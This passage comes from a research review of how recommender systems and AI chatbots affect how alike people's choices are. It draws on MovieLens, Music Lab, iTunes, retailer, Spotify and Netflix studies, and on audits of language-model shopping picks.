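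To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose β is 1 and the common part has a variance of 1 across items. Users' starting guesses about their private tastes have a variance of 0.25, and their true tastes differ from those guesses with a further variance of 1. The correlation between two users' rankings is the shared variance divided by the total.

| Condition | What a user ranks items by | Correlation between two users' rankings |
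|---|---|---|
| No recommendation, first choice | private guess | 0 |
| Recommendation, first choice | private guess + common part | 1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.80 |
| Full information | true private taste + common part | 1 ÷ 2.25 = 0.44 |

Users then learn something about their private tastes by trying items, and their rankings drift apart. But someone who tries 20 of 200 items learns little unless ρ is high.

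Full information is a useful benchmark because it shows how much people's choices would overlap if everyone chose what was best for them. Users' choices overlap more than this when they have recommendations. They overlap less when users have none, because users then miss good items that they would have liked as much as anyone.

This partly answers what happens when a recommender can also predict private taste, which the simplified model left open. Better predictions of taste would move users from the recommendation condition towards full information. Overlap in their choices would fall but stay higher than with no recommendation, as long as the common part has some weight. Recommenders should therefore make choices most alike through this mechanism when they identify quality well but individual taste poorly.

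### What recommenders can know

The easiest assumption to check is that a recommender knows the common part perfectly and the private part not at all. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2024) provides data for checking this. MovieLens is a free, non-commercial film-recommendation site run by a research group at the University of Minnesota. For over a year, members were asked on its homepage how they expected to rate films they had not seen and how sure they were.

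Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, compared those guesses with the ratings that members gave later. They found 551 cases, from 277 members, in which the rating came at least a day after the guess. They describe a rating as the sum of a film's common appeal, the member's general generosity with stars, the personal match between the two, and noise specific to the occasion. The common appeal and the personal match are close to the model's common and private parts.

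| Predictor | Correlation with the later rating | Correlation with what the averages leave unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Member's own guess | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Best combination of machine forecasts | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| MovieLens's own prediction | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Film's average rating | 0.25 | 0.01 |

The right-hand column shows what remains of each rating after subtracting a baseline built from the member's and the film's averages, so it is the best available stand-in for private taste. The algorithms Chen and colleagues trained predicted a fair amount of it, which contradicts the model. MovieLens's own system predicted very little, so the model describes that site reasonably well but a stronger recommender poorly. MovieLens's system also overestimated the later ratings by half a star on average.

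The data support the other half of the assumption, that viewers know something about their own taste that the system does not. Adding a viewer's guess to all the machine forecasts reduced the prediction error by 26%.

The sample makes a film's average rating look like a weaker guide in these figures than it is. Most of the films came from the hundred that MovieLens had ranked highest for each member, and members rated only films they went on to watch. When all the films are fairly good, differences in their overall quality explain little of the variation in ratings. On older films with many ratings, the machines did as well as the members or better.

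An average rating may not measure common value. In *Beyond the Stars*, Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto (2026) ran an online experiment in which participants chose products with the help of other people's ratings. When everyone ranked the products the same way, ratings raised earnings. When tastes differed by type of consumer, ratings did not change average earnings but shifted money towards whichever type the early ratings happened to favour. A system that shows people average ratings can therefore align their choices with the tastes of its first users.

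### Asking viewers what they expect

The remaining assumptions are that viewers choose short-sightedly, generalise from one item to similar ones, and treat a recommendation as information. In *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (2022), Aridor, Kluver and colleagues tested these ideas on MovieLens in 2021.

For each participant, the researchers took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and divided them into groups of three with adjacent ranks. They randomly assigned one film from each group to a control set, one to a set shown only in surveys, and one to a set that the site could recommend. The three sets were therefore equally promising for that person. On each visit, at most once a day, participants saw the titles and posters of ten films. For each film they had not watched, they gave an expected rating and said how certain they were. The homepage then showed eight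 "top picks", all from the recommendable set. The analysis covers 1,006 people who took part for at least a week.

The model assumes that viewers choose whatever looks best now. Viewers who planned ahead would sometimes pick a film they were unsure about, to learn whether that part of the catalogue was worth exploring. They would narrow their choices less on their own, so a recommender would have less to add. Aridor and colleagues found the opposite tendency. Participants were about 1 percentage point more likely to watch a film for each extra star of expected rating, and about 3 points less likely at the highest level of uncertainty than at the lowest. The larger dataset from 2024 shows the same pattern. These are associations, but they fit cautious, short-sighted viewers better than curious ones. The model also leaves out boredom, and someone who tires of thrillers after the fifth will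 vary her choices without a recommender.

MovieLens scores each film on 1,128 tags, so the distance between films can be measured in far more dimensions than on a ring. By this measure, the films closest to *Lady Bird* are *Booksmart*, *Eighth Grade* and *Wildlife*. Participants expected similar ratings for films that were close together, and were more certain about films close to ones they had already watched. These findings support the idea behind ρ. The ring is still a crude model, because every position on it is alike. In a real catalogue, some films may resemble a great many others, and people who start from different films could end up choosing these even without a recommender.

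A recommendation can bring a film to mind or tell the viewer something about how good it is, and the experiment separates these two effects. The model includes only the second, because its users already know that all 200 items exist. A survey question about a film brings it to mind without conveying any opinion of it.

| How the researchers identified viewing | Control films watched | Survey-only films watched | Recommendable films watched |
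|---|---|---|---|
| Any rating entered | 1.2% | 2.3% | 3.6% |
| Stricter check on the viewing date | 1.2% | 1.4% | 3.2% |

The percentages cover groups of three in which at least one film appeared in a survey or a recommendation. By the stricter measure, mentioning a film in a survey had very little effect, while making it eligible for recommendation more than doubled its chance. By the looser measure, the survey had a larger effect, perhaps because being asked about a film prompts people to rate one they saw long ago.

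The June 2026 version, *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues), also concludes that information matters more than exposure, particularly for less experienced consumers.

If recommendations work by informing people, they should change what people expect. In *The Value of Recommender Systems* (2021), the registered plan for their experiment, Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues predicted that a recommendation would bring a viewer's expected rating closer to the site's prediction and make her less uncertain. On average, the recommendations in the experiment had neither effect.

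The effect of a recommendation depended on how uncertain people had been beforehand. On an uncertainty scale from 0 to 1, the estimates imply that a recommendation lowered the score of the least certain participants by about 0.02 and raised that of the most certain by about the same amount. It also moved the least certain participants' expected ratings about 0.05 stars closer to the site's prediction. The researchers had not included this dependence in their registered hypothesis, so it deserves less weight than a result they had predicted.

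These shifts in belief are also too small to explain the viewing figures. Given the association between beliefs and viewing, they would raise the chance of watching a film by roughly 0.1 percentage points, whereas the recommendable set gained 1.8 points over the survey-only set by the stricter measure. Aridor and colleagues point out that their test is conservative, because they could measure a changed belief only if the participant had not yet watched the film. Anyone whom a recommendation had already convinced to watch it dropped out of the comparison.

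Recommendations also led people to look for more information, raising the chance that a participant would open a film's details page by 4.5 percentage points from a base of 1.2%. Mentioning a film in a survey had no such effect. Participants who opened the page became more certain and moved about 0.19 stars closer to the site's prediction, but people who choose to look may be more open to changing their minds.

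People may also have watched recommended films more because they saw them more often. A survey showed a film once or twice, while a top pick could appear first on the homepage over many visits. The experiment cannot separate the effect of this repetition from the effect of the information the recommendation conveyed.

Recommendations also did not change beliefs about similar films. Participants were surer about a film after watching others like it, but not after the site had recommended others like it. In the model, the recommender tells people the common value of every item at once. On MovieLens, any information people got from a recommendation seems to have been only about the recommended film, so shared information would align people one title at a time, and only on titles that the site showed to many of them.

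In the model, a recommendation is a true fact that viewers weigh correctly. The registered plan cites earlier work by Dan Cosley and colleagues, who found that a displayed prediction could raise or lower the rating people gave to films they had already seen. Those people needed no information about the film, so the prediction must have influenced them in some way other than by informing them. A prediction that sways everyone who sees it could align their choices even if it were wrong.

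The experiment tracks each person's beliefs and viewing but does not measure overlap between participants. Its design would have reduced any overlap, because the site left a different random two-thirds of each person's most promising films out of the recommendations.

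## Other causes of sameness: popularity, shared models and shared taste

In the model of Aridor and colleagues, people's choices converge because a recommender gives everyone the same accurate information about quality. Choices can also converge without anyone learning about quality, because a system keeps promoting past bestsellers, millions of people ask one chatbot the same question, or people had similar tastes to begin with. All of these raise both the Jaccard index and the HHI, so neither is enough to identify the cause.

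### Past sales decide what people see

Popularity bias is a recommender's tendency to favour items that already have many users, because it has more data on them. Collaborative filtering is prone to it, since it cannot recommend a film that nobody has watched, however much people would enjoy it. *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (Fleder and Hosanagar, 2008) modelled the problem with two urns of coloured balls.

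The model has two products, white and black. The balls in the first urn represent what customers would buy without advice, and a fraction p of them are white. The second urn holds the sales history and starts with one ball of each colour. Every customer then goes through the same steps:

1. She draws a ball from the first urn and puts it back. Its colour is the product she would buy on her own.
2. The recommender suggests the colour with more balls in the second urn, or picks at random if the numbers are equal.
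3. She follows the suggestion with probability r and otherwise keeps to her own choice.
4. A ball of the colour she bought goes into the second urn, and the next customer arrives.

The chance that the next customer buys white is therefore p(1 − r) while white is behind and p(1 − r) + r while it is ahead. If p = 0.55 (a slight preference for white) and r = 0.75 (an influential recommender), that chance is about 0.14 when white is behind and 0.89 when it is ahead. Eventually one colour gains a lead that it never loses, and white's share of sales settles at one of those two numbers. Without the recommender, it would settle at 0.55.

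Which product wins depends largely on luck among the first few customers. With these values, Fleder and Hosanagar's formula gives white, the product most customers prefer, only about a 52% chance of winning.

Chance affects the outcome less when the recommender is weak. With p = 0.9 and r = 0.25, white always wins, and its share grows from 0.90 to 0.93. With p = 0.6 and the same r, white ends with a share of 0.70 in about four runs out of five. In the other runs it ends with 0.45, so sales are more even than they would have been without a recommender. When r exceeds one half, either colour can win, no matter how strongly customers prefer the other.

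Nobody in this model learns anything. The recommendation contains no facts about either product, and the sales count is a poor guide to which one people like, because early purchases influence all later ones.

Two products are too few to show how varied one person's purchases are, so Fleder and Hosanagar also ran a simulation with 50 consumers and 50 products. Each consumer and each product is a point on a two-dimensional map, and consumers prefer products close to them. At the start, each consumer knows many of the products in the middle of the map and a few near her own position. A recommendation makes her permanently aware of a product and briefly raises the chance that she buys it. She can buy the same product more than once, as people do with streamed music.

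They tested two main recommenders. The standard collaborative filter finds the consumers with the most similar purchase histories and recommends whatever they bought most. The other takes the number of times those consumers bought each product and divides it by the product's total sales, which favours products unusually popular with similar people over products popular with everyone. The figures are averages over 1,000 runs.

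| | No recommender | Standard filter | Popularity discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of sales | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Products a consumer knows of | 5.98 | 6.33 | 6.79 |
| Different products a consumer buys | 1.67 | 1.47 | 1.83 |

The right-hand column shows the same paradox as the belief model, through a different mechanism. Each consumer buys a wider range of products, yet total demand is more concentrated. In the journal version, Fleder and Hosanagar (2009) list this among their three main results. With the standard filter, consumers learned of more products but bought fewer different ones, so the paradox did not appear in purchases. The discounted filter had a small effect on concentration, and in 16% of runs it spread sales more evenly.

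When recommendations only made consumers aware of a product and did not make them likelier to buy it, the standard filter raised the Gini coefficient by just 1.4% and the discounted filter lowered it by the same amount. Most of the concentration therefore comes from recommendations making consumers likelier to buy the suggested products. The effect also depends on what the filter replaces. A list of the five best sellers gave a Gini coefficient of 0.85, so replacing such a list with either filter would make a shop's sales less concentrated.

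For *Online Monoculture and the End of the Niche*, Slee wrote a similar program to show people why their own experience of discovery could mislead them. In it, 48 customers each made 75 choices among 48 products. In one run, "Internet World", the recommender suggested whatever was most popular among all the customers. In the other, "Offline World", Slee paired customers at random and based each one's suggestions only on their partner's choices. Customers tried more different products on average in Internet World (3.5 against 2.4), but choices overall were more concentrated, with a Gini coefficient of 0.79 against 0.52. One product took more than 1,500 of the 3,600 choices in Internet World. Slee compared Internet World to a crowd on one high hill, where everyone sees further but they all miss the same things.

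Slee says he chose these two runs because they made the point. Much of the gap also comes from one customer who tried 38 products; without that customer, Internet World's average would be about 2.8. His baseline favours the offline world as well. A commenter on Farrell's *Tom Slee on monopoly populism and cultural niches* (2009), a blog post about the illustration, objected that in a real record shop three or four staff advise everybody, which might produce even less variety than pooling all the customers' opinions.

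Simulated customers follow whatever rule the programmer gave them, so evidence from real people is stronger. In the Music Lab experiment, which Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published in 2006, visitors to a website listened to songs by little-known bands and could download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the songs. Others also saw how many earlier visitors had downloaded each one, and the researchers divided this group among several copies of the site, each with its own counts. Visible counts made the hits bigger, and different songs became hits in different copies. The best songs seldom failed and the worst seldom succeeded, but luck mattered a great deal for the songs in between. The site made no personal recommendations, so the download counts were enough to produce these effects.

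### One model answers many people

Chatbots run on large language models, which learn patterns from huge amounts of text and use them to write answers. One version of a model may serve millions of people. If they all ask for a good moisturiser and say nothing about themselves, the answers depend on the same question and the same training, so people can get the same recommendation even if the model uses no sales data. Popularity still affects the answers because the training text mentions famous brands more often, but new purchases don't change what the model has learned until its developer retrains it.

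Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 measure how concentrated such suggestions are. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop where AI agents bought one of eight products in each category for "a typical person", with the products' positions shuffled at random. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one fitness watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose that watch about 25% of the time. Some brands of stapler never sold. If everyone sent Claude Sonnet 4 to buy a watch, any two buyers would have at least a 24% chance of getting the same one, compared with 12.5% if the eight watches sold equally.

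Equal sales are a poor benchmark, though, because human shoppers have favourites too. In *The Basic B**** Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025), 348 participants picked 10 to 15 titles each from catalogues of 150 films, 150 books and 150 podcasts. AI agents then picked the same number for each participant. A generic agent had no information about the person, and a personalised agent had a 20-line summary drawn from the person's ChatGPT history. The table shows how the agents' picks differed from the participants' own, in standard deviations.

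| | Generic agent | Personalised agent |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness (how unpopular the titles are) | −1.42 | +0.48 |
| Spread across genres | +0.25 | +0.02 |
| Distance between the titles | +0.26 | −0.17 |

The generic agent made each person's list more varied but moved everyone towards popular titles. It chose for people without telling them anything about quality. The personalised agent kept people's lists more distinct from one another, but the titles within each list were more alike.

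Distinctiveness here measures how popular the titles are and only indirectly how much people's lists overlap. The result for personalised agents is less certain than the table suggests. In another study, Matz and colleagues had GPT-4o choose between pairs of pages that 1,000 Facebook users already followed. Both agents chose more popular pages than random picks would have, but the personalised agent did so less (0.08 standard deviations against 0.21).

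Merely letting a chatbot arrange the catalogue had almost no effect on participants' selections, which were about equally distinctive and varied whether the titles appeared in random order, an order chosen by a generic chatbot or a personalised order. Participants could see every title in each case, whereas a Netflix member looks at only a few of those on offer.

Audits of chatbots' answers about real businesses give a mixed picture, partly because they measure concentration differently. Pitenin (2026), in *Invisible to the Machine*, put 96 questions about where to eat and drink in two areas of Bali to four AI systems over seven days, and checked the 2,208 answers against a census of 4,776 venues. The systems left out 85.6% of the venues entirely, which alone puts the Gini coefficient above 0.85. But the most recommended venue received only 1.9% of the recommendations, and since the HHI can't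 exceed the largest share, it is at most 0.019. The questions came from eight invented kinds of customer, from backpackers to business hosts, which would spread the recommendations more widely than a single question would. Norly, a company with a commercial interest in the subject, funded and ran the study.

Żatuchin (2026), in *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?*, asked three AI systems 250 questions about five industries. Żatuchin also works for Rankfor.AI, a firm that tracks how AI systems present brands. The study sampled ten brands from each industry and found that mentions were spread among them much more evenly than company size. For business software, the Gini coefficient was 0.19 for mentions and 0.81 for company size. However, a chatbot usually names several brands at once, and long lists can overlap a great deal even when mentions are evenly spread. For 204 of the 250 questions, at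 least one brand appeared in 80% or more of the answers.

A third audit, *The Popular Get More Popular* (Monaco, Lenti and Pierri, 2026), collected 19,200 answers to shopping questions for the Italian market. The systems named brands in the most popular fifth, as measured by Google searches, 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand. Adding a short description of the buyer, such as her budget and experience, somewhat weakened the link with popularity. This fits Matz and colleagues' finding that the generic agent favoured popular titles most.

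None of these studies tracked what people later bought. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026), a review of the field, describes the consequences for consumer markets and total demand as underexplored.

### Taste that was alike already

Shared taste produces some overlap even without a recommender, chatbot or download counter. If 60% of viewers have the same favourite film and everyone watches only their favourite, two viewers chosen at random will watch the same film at least 36% of the time. Fully informed users in the 2019 model overlapped for the same reason.

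It is hard to say how much of the sameness in real markets comes from shared taste. Fleder and Hosanagar chose the settings of their simulation to give a Gini coefficient of 0.72 before any recommendations, so that figure is not an estimate. It matches the average of published figures for real markets: 0.70 for an online clothing retailer, 0.724 for debut albums and about 0.75 for online books. In the simulation it arises partly because most consumers' tastes lie near the middle of the map and partly because they have all heard of the products there. The second reason has more to do with advertising than with taste.

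Matz and colleagues provide a more direct measure. Compared with random picks from the same catalogues, their participants' own choices were about 0.63 standard deviations less distinctive, and the generic agent's choices were 2.05 standard deviations less distinctive. People's own choices therefore went about 30% of the way from random picks to the agent's level of conformity. This measure too mixes liking with recognition, since someone may choose a famous film just because she has heard of it.

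Shared taste also makes a platform's records misleading. A recommender that predicts well will show people many things they would have chosen anyway, so the same titles will appear in their lists and their viewing histories even if the lists changed nothing. Only overlap beyond that found among similar people without the recommender can count as its effect.

### How to tell the causes apart

The four explanations, counting shared information, make different predictions about three things that researchers can check.

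| Cause | Does the winner change if the process starts again? | Does the sameness survive without popularity data? | Are the winners better items? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared information about quality | No | Yes, if the system can learn about quality in another way | Yes |
| Popularity reinforcement | Often, if the recommender is influential | No | Only loosely |
| One model answering many people | Not within one version of the model | Yes | Depends on what the model knows |
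| Shared taste | No | Yes | Yes, by the buyers' own standards |

The most direct test for popularity reinforcement is to start the process again and see whether the same item wins, as the Music Lab experiment did by running separate copies of its site. If the winner changes, that is good evidence that early luck mattered. Reinforcement can still be present when the winner stays the same, because in the urn model with p = 0.9 and r = 0.25 the same item wins every time and its share is still inflated.

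Chatbots' recommendations vary from one answer to the next, but around a stable average. Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query* reports research by the firm SparkToro in which ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews returned the same list of brands less than 1% of the time when asked the same question repeatedly. Yet when Żatuchin put the same questions to the same three systems in February and September 2026, the two rankings of brands by how often they appeared had a correlation of 0.994. The favourite is more likely to change when the model changes. The three systems agreed on the most frequently named brand for only 57% of the questions in February and 61% in September, and in the mock shop of Allouah and colleagues an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash substantially changed the products' market shares. In the urn model, by contrast, rerunning the same system can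 produce a different winner.

Popularity data is hard to remove completely. Fleder and Hosanagar's discounted filter cut the rise in the Gini coefficient from 0.09 to 0.02, but it still used purchases to find similar consumers and to choose what to recommend. Purchases are also one of a recommender's main sources of information about quality, so deleting them would remove shared information along with popularity reinforcement. Ratings from users whom the platform had asked to try randomly chosen items would separate the two better, because an item's score would not depend on how many people had already seen it.

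Chatbots favour popular brands even with web search switched off. In the audit by Monaco and colleagues, brands that people searched for ten times as often appeared in 0.87 more answers per hundred without web search and 0.89 more with it, so the preference is already in the model. The researchers then changed only the names on a product page and had four models rank it as one of five pages. The page fell by an average of 0.44 places when it carried an invented brand and product name. When it carried the name of another real brand, its rank did not differ significantly between well-known and obscure brands. When the content is the same, the models seem to favour names they recognise, but not big brands over obscure ones.

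AI recommendations track quality better in some markets than in others. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets*, compared AI recommendations in large American cities with official records. When the model could search the web, it recommended nursing homes with star ratings well above average and financial advisory firms with a lower rate of misconduct disclosures than the official register. Without search, the firms' rate was up to 3.6 times that of the register. Restaurants have no official quality register, so Ibrahim and Zaki used customers' reviews. The recommended restaurants had three to five times as many reviews as a typical one, but their ratings were at most a tenth of a star higher. In Bali, Pitenin found that having many reviews or a website made a venue more likely to appear in an answer, but a higher rating did not. Ratings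 affected only the order within an answer, with better-rated venues more likely to come first. For places to eat, this looks more like a preference for well-documented venues than like shared information about quality, although star ratings are only a rough guide to quality.

A model can respond strongly to quality when it has comparable figures for every option. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) asked three models to recommend one of ten skincare products with identical specifications. One product had a real brand name and nine had invented names, and the models chose the real brand in all 670 trials. From later trials in which an invented brand had a slightly higher rating, Chu and Hou estimate that an advantage of 0.075 stars would be enough for the models to choose it half the time. A brand's fame would therefore make people's choices more alike mostly when the model has nothing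 else to separate the products.

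## What field studies found, and what they compared

In Fleder and Hosanagar's simulation, the same recommender made sales more concentrated than they were with no recommender, but less concentrated than with a list of best sellers. Studies of real platforms have compared personalised recommendations with no recommendations, a popularity list, or an older version of the same system, and much of the disagreement between their findings comes from this choice of baseline.

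### Recommendations against none

Three studies compare people who used recommendations with people who did not. They cover the years up to 2013 and tested methods that the largest platforms have since moved beyond.

Nguyen (2014) tracked MovieLens members' ratings over time to see whether the films each member watched became more alike. The researchers left out each member's first 15 ratings, because the site had picked those films to learn a newcomer's taste, and the next three months of ratings, when members might still be rating films they had seen before joining. They divided the remaining ratings into blocks of ten and used the site's tag scores to measure how similar the films in each block were. They then compared members who had taken recommendations in at least half of their blocks with members who had never taken any.

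Members' choices narrowed over time, but less among those who followed recommendations. The recommendations also became narrower as members kept rating. Nguyen concluded that some narrowing happens simply as people develop preferences. Aridor and colleagues built their 2019 model to explain this finding.

The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the people who ignored the recommendations still used a site that offered them, and they chose to ignore them. Curious viewers may be more likely both to take suggestions and to keep varying what they watch, so an effect of their curiosity could look like an effect of the recommender. The researchers measured neither overlap between members nor the concentration of viewing. Their study therefore supports the first half of the coordination pattern, a wider range for each person, but doesn't test whether people's choices become more alike.

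Hosanagar, Fleder and colleagues (2014), in *Will the Global Village Fracture Into Tribes?*, measured overlap in a study of a free add-on for iTunes, Apple's music player. While a song played, the add-on suggested music by the six artists most similar to the one playing. The similarity scores were based 90% on the content of the music and 10% on other users' behaviour (collaborative filtering), so the recommender was mostly content-based.

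When someone installed the add-on, it copied the dated history of their music library, so the researchers could see what people had added before they received any suggestions. They compared 858 people who registered in March 2007 with 858 who registered in May or later, matching the groups on library size and past downloads. For each group, they compared January and February with March and April. The second group did not yet have the add-on in those months, so their libraries showed what similar people did without it.

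| | Users with the add-on | Matched users without it |
|---|---|---|
| Songs added per user | 113 → 202 | 124 → 114 |
| Different artists per user | 37 → 66 | 37 → 34 |
| Pairs of users with an artist in common | 24% → 46% | 20% → 20% |
| Gini coefficient of purchases | 0.906 → 0.877 | 0.905 → 0.908 |

The per-user figures are the paper's totals divided by 858, assuming that its larger count of artists includes an artist once for each person who added a song by that artist. People with the add-on drew on more artists, and more of them had an artist in common. Both results fit the coordination pattern.

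Demand became less concentrated even as overlap rose. Both can happen because mean overlap is roughly T² × HHI, where T is the number of artists per person and HHI measures concentration. T rose by a factor of about 1.8, so T² more than tripled, and concentration could fall a good deal without reducing overlap.

Hosanagar and colleagues separated this volume effect from a change in what people chose. They drew a random sample of the later songs, equal in number to the earlier ones, and measured overlap again. The share of pairs of users with a common artist rose from 24% to 35%. After comparison with the control group, about 44% of the original effect remained.

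Equalising the number of songs does not quite equalise the number of artists, however. Suppose someone adds ten albums of ten songs each, all by different artists. A random half of those songs will almost certainly still include all ten artists, whereas someone who added only 50 songs might have added five albums by five artists. The sampled data would therefore show some extra overlap that is due to volume. A second measure, cosine distance, should suffer less from this because it compares the proportions in which two people divide their songs among artists. By this measure too, about 44% of the effect came from people's choices and the rest from volume.

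The researchers tested whether listeners would split into groups that became more uniform internally and grew further apart from each other. They sorted users into five clusters by the artists they bought and found no such split. With purchase volume held equal, people in different clusters became more similar, while people in the same cluster did not become significantly more or less similar. The shift was small in absolute terms, with the average cosine distance falling from 0.990 to 0.984 on a scale where 1 means two people have no artist in common.

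The add-on made people's choices more alike without telling them anything about quality. Its suggestions depended on the artist playing, so two listeners who played the same artist would see the same six names. But people chose whether to install it, and those who did may have been getting more interested in music anyway. The researchers report checks suggesting that this is unlikely to explain the result. They also excluded users who uninstalled the add-on, which they acknowledge could exaggerate the effect.

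Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, analysed a randomised experiment. For two weeks in August 2013, one of the five largest retailers in North America varied what visitors to its Canadian website saw on product pages. The data cover 1,138,238 users and 82,290 products. Most users saw no recommendations. About 137,000 saw a panel of products that buyers of the item had also bought, and about 125,000 saw a panel based on what people had viewed. Both panels used a method published in 2001, and the retailer's software recalculated the similarities between products every three days.

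Both panels made purchases more concentrated overall. Lee and Hosanagar computed the Gini coefficient over subcategories such as "speakers", separately for each of the shop's sixteen departments. With the purchase-based panel it rose in fifteen departments, statistically significantly in seven. The largest increase was in outdoor living, from 0.57 to 0.72. With the view-based panel it rose in twelve, significantly in four.

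The study found no consistent change in the variety of each individual's purchases, but its data could hardly have shown one. Only 1.5% of users bought anything, and those who did averaged about two and a half purchases each. The individual Gini coefficient was calculated across all 963 subcategories in the shop, including those the person never bought from. Someone who bought a single product would therefore score 0.999, whichever subcategory it came from, and the averages for all groups were about 0.998.

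Lee and Hosanagar also looked for exploration by drawing a network that links two subcategories if at least one person bought from both.

| | No recommendations | Purchase-based panel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of purchases in the top subcategory | 2.2% | 5.6% |
| Share of purchases in the top five | 10.0% | 14.5% |
| Average number of lines from each of the top five | 36 | 52 |

People with the panel each bought more kinds of product, but as a group they concentrated their purchases on fewer of them. Lee and Hosanagar call this correlated exploration. Among film buyers, they found a significant rise in individual variety and a significant fall in overall variety, although this group had only 993 people.

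The experiment did not measure overlap between pairs of people. Purchases per buyer barely changed, so a large rise in concentration should have raised overlap, at least at the subcategory level. Barlacchi and colleagues cite this experiment as an example of the diversity paradox. The evidence for the aggregate half of the paradox is strong, but the individual half rests on the network and on films.

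Niche subcategories, those in the bottom half of the ranking, sold more per user with either panel than without one. They still lost market share because popular subcategories gained more. Measures such as the Gini coefficient depend only on market shares, so they don't show the rise in niche sales.

This experiment doesn't show why people converged. A panel built from past purchases carries information about quality, but it also favours products that already sell well. Any two newcomers who opened the same product page saw the same suggestions, which could have made their choices more alike even if the suggestions were poor.

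### Personalised recommendations against a popularity list

Results differed in an experiment that kept the recommendation panel fixed and changed only its contents. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, by Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, analysed this experiment, which covered 852,937 Spotify subscribers in 17 countries in April and May 2019. None had played a podcast on Spotify before, and all had a shelf of ten suggestions called "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the app's home screen. For each person in the control group, the shelf listed the ten podcasts most popular among people of the same gender, age group and country. For the treatment group, a neural network chose the podcasts by using each person's music listening and demographic details to predict which ones they would follow.

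Personalisation raised the number of podcast streams per user by 28.90%. Almost all the gain came from new listeners, and the share of users who played any podcast rose from 4.8% to about 6.5%. Holtz and colleagues estimate that people who would have listened to podcasts whichever list they saw played slightly fewer with the personalised one.

The researchers measured the variety of each person's listening with Shannon entropy over Spotify's thirteen podcast categories. Among people who played at least one podcast, entropy was 11.51% lower in the personalised group. Among all users it was 21.16% higher, mostly because a person who played nothing has an entropy of zero and personalisation reduced the number of such people. The comparison among listeners is also imperfect, because personalisation drew in people who would otherwise not have listened, so the two groups of listeners were no longer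 randomly matched. The researchers therefore used a statistical method to estimate the effect on people who would have listened either way, and found a fall of 11.29%.

A typical listener played only about one and a half podcasts during the test, so the entropy figures depend heavily on how podcasts were labelled. Podcasters choose their own category tags, and the researchers divided each stream equally among the podcast's tags. One stream of a podcast with four tags gives an entropy of 1.39 (using natural logarithms), while one stream of a podcast with a single tag gives 0. The control group's average was 0.62. If the popular podcasts had more tags than the personalised ones, personalisation would lower entropy even if people's listening hadn't really narrowed. Holtz and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the fall came from this.

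Listeners also became less like one another. The researchers measured how far each listener's mix of categories was from the group's average mix, and their index of this distance rose by 5.96%, from 0.710 to 0.753. This is partly the same finding as the fall in entropy. If each person's listening becomes less varied while the overall mix of categories stays the same, the differences between people must grow, as they do when moving from C back to A in the ring example.

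The index does not show whether people played the same podcasts, because two people who listened to different true-crime podcasts would count as identical. But concentration across individual podcasts also fell, with the Gini coefficient for the top 1,000 dropping from 0.692 to 0.642.

These results are the reverse of the coordination pattern, because each person's listening narrowed while the group's became more varied. The group's listening became more varied because the control group had received only shared information, with everyone of the same gender, age group and country seeing the same ten podcasts. Replacing that list with suggestions that differed from person to person was almost certain to make people less alike.

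The first half is harder to reconcile with the 2019 model of Aridor and colleagues. In that model, people who know their private tastes exactly overlap less than people who know only the common value, but they don't choose from a narrower range. Spotify's system could only estimate people's tastes. It inferred their interest in podcasts from the music they listened to, and may have filled each person's shelf with a single predicted category, whereas a popularity list mixes categories regardless of individual taste.

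The effects shrank quickly after the test ended, and some disappeared. They were also concentrated on the home screen, where the suggestions appeared. Entropy fell by 17.70% for podcasts played from the home screen and by 3.31% for podcasts found elsewhere in the app. The difference between people rose significantly only for plays from the home screen. Two weeks of personalised suggestions changed what people played during the test, but there is little sign that their tastes changed.

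### A new personalised system against an older one

Large platforms today have to decide whether to replace a good personalised system with a slightly better one, and neither earlier baseline matches that decision. The Netflix experiment of Aridor and colleagues tests such a replacement. It covered 8,559,252 subscribers for 60 days between February and April 2025. The control group kept the recommender as it stood at the start, while the treatment group had the live version, to which engineers added each improvement as it was ready. These included new model designs, different weights for signals such as viewing time and thumbs-up ratings, specialised rankers for parts of the interface, and better input data. None targeted titles by popularity.

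The researchers sorted titles by number of plays. They called the top 5% superstars, the bottom half the long tail and everything in between the middle tail.

| Outcome | Change with the improved system |
|---|---|
| HHI of recommendations | −5.7% |
| HHI of plays | −1.2% |
| Distinct titles per user | +1.2% |
| Plays | +0.62% |
| Viewing hours | +0.37% |
| Days with at least one play | +0.21% |

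Recommendations shifted from superstars to the middle tail, plays shifted the same way but less, and the long tail hardly changed. Plays probably shifted less because people can search for a famous title or carry on with a series whatever the homepage recommends. The gains look small, but they came from about two months of routine work. Aridor and colleagues cite an estimate that going back to matrix factorisation, Netflix's main method ten years earlier, would reduce by 4% the number of days on which members watch something. The gains in the experiment were about a twentieth of that size.

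Their explanation builds on popularity bias. In their model, each viewer has one title that would suit her best. The system finds it with some probability, and when it fails, it recommends a superstar instead. If p is the share of viewers whose best title is of a given type and q is the chance that the system finds it, then

share of recommendations for the middle tail = p(middle) × q(middle)

The formula for the long tail is the same. Superstars get everything else, including all the failures. In this invented example, the system becomes better at recognising people's tastes.

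| Type of title | Viewers it suits best | Found by old system | Share of old recommendations | Found by new system | Share of new recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superstar | 50% | always | 79% | always | 74.8% |
| Middle tail | 40% | 50% | 20% | 60% | 24% |
| Long tail | 10% | 10% | 1% | 12% | 1.2% |

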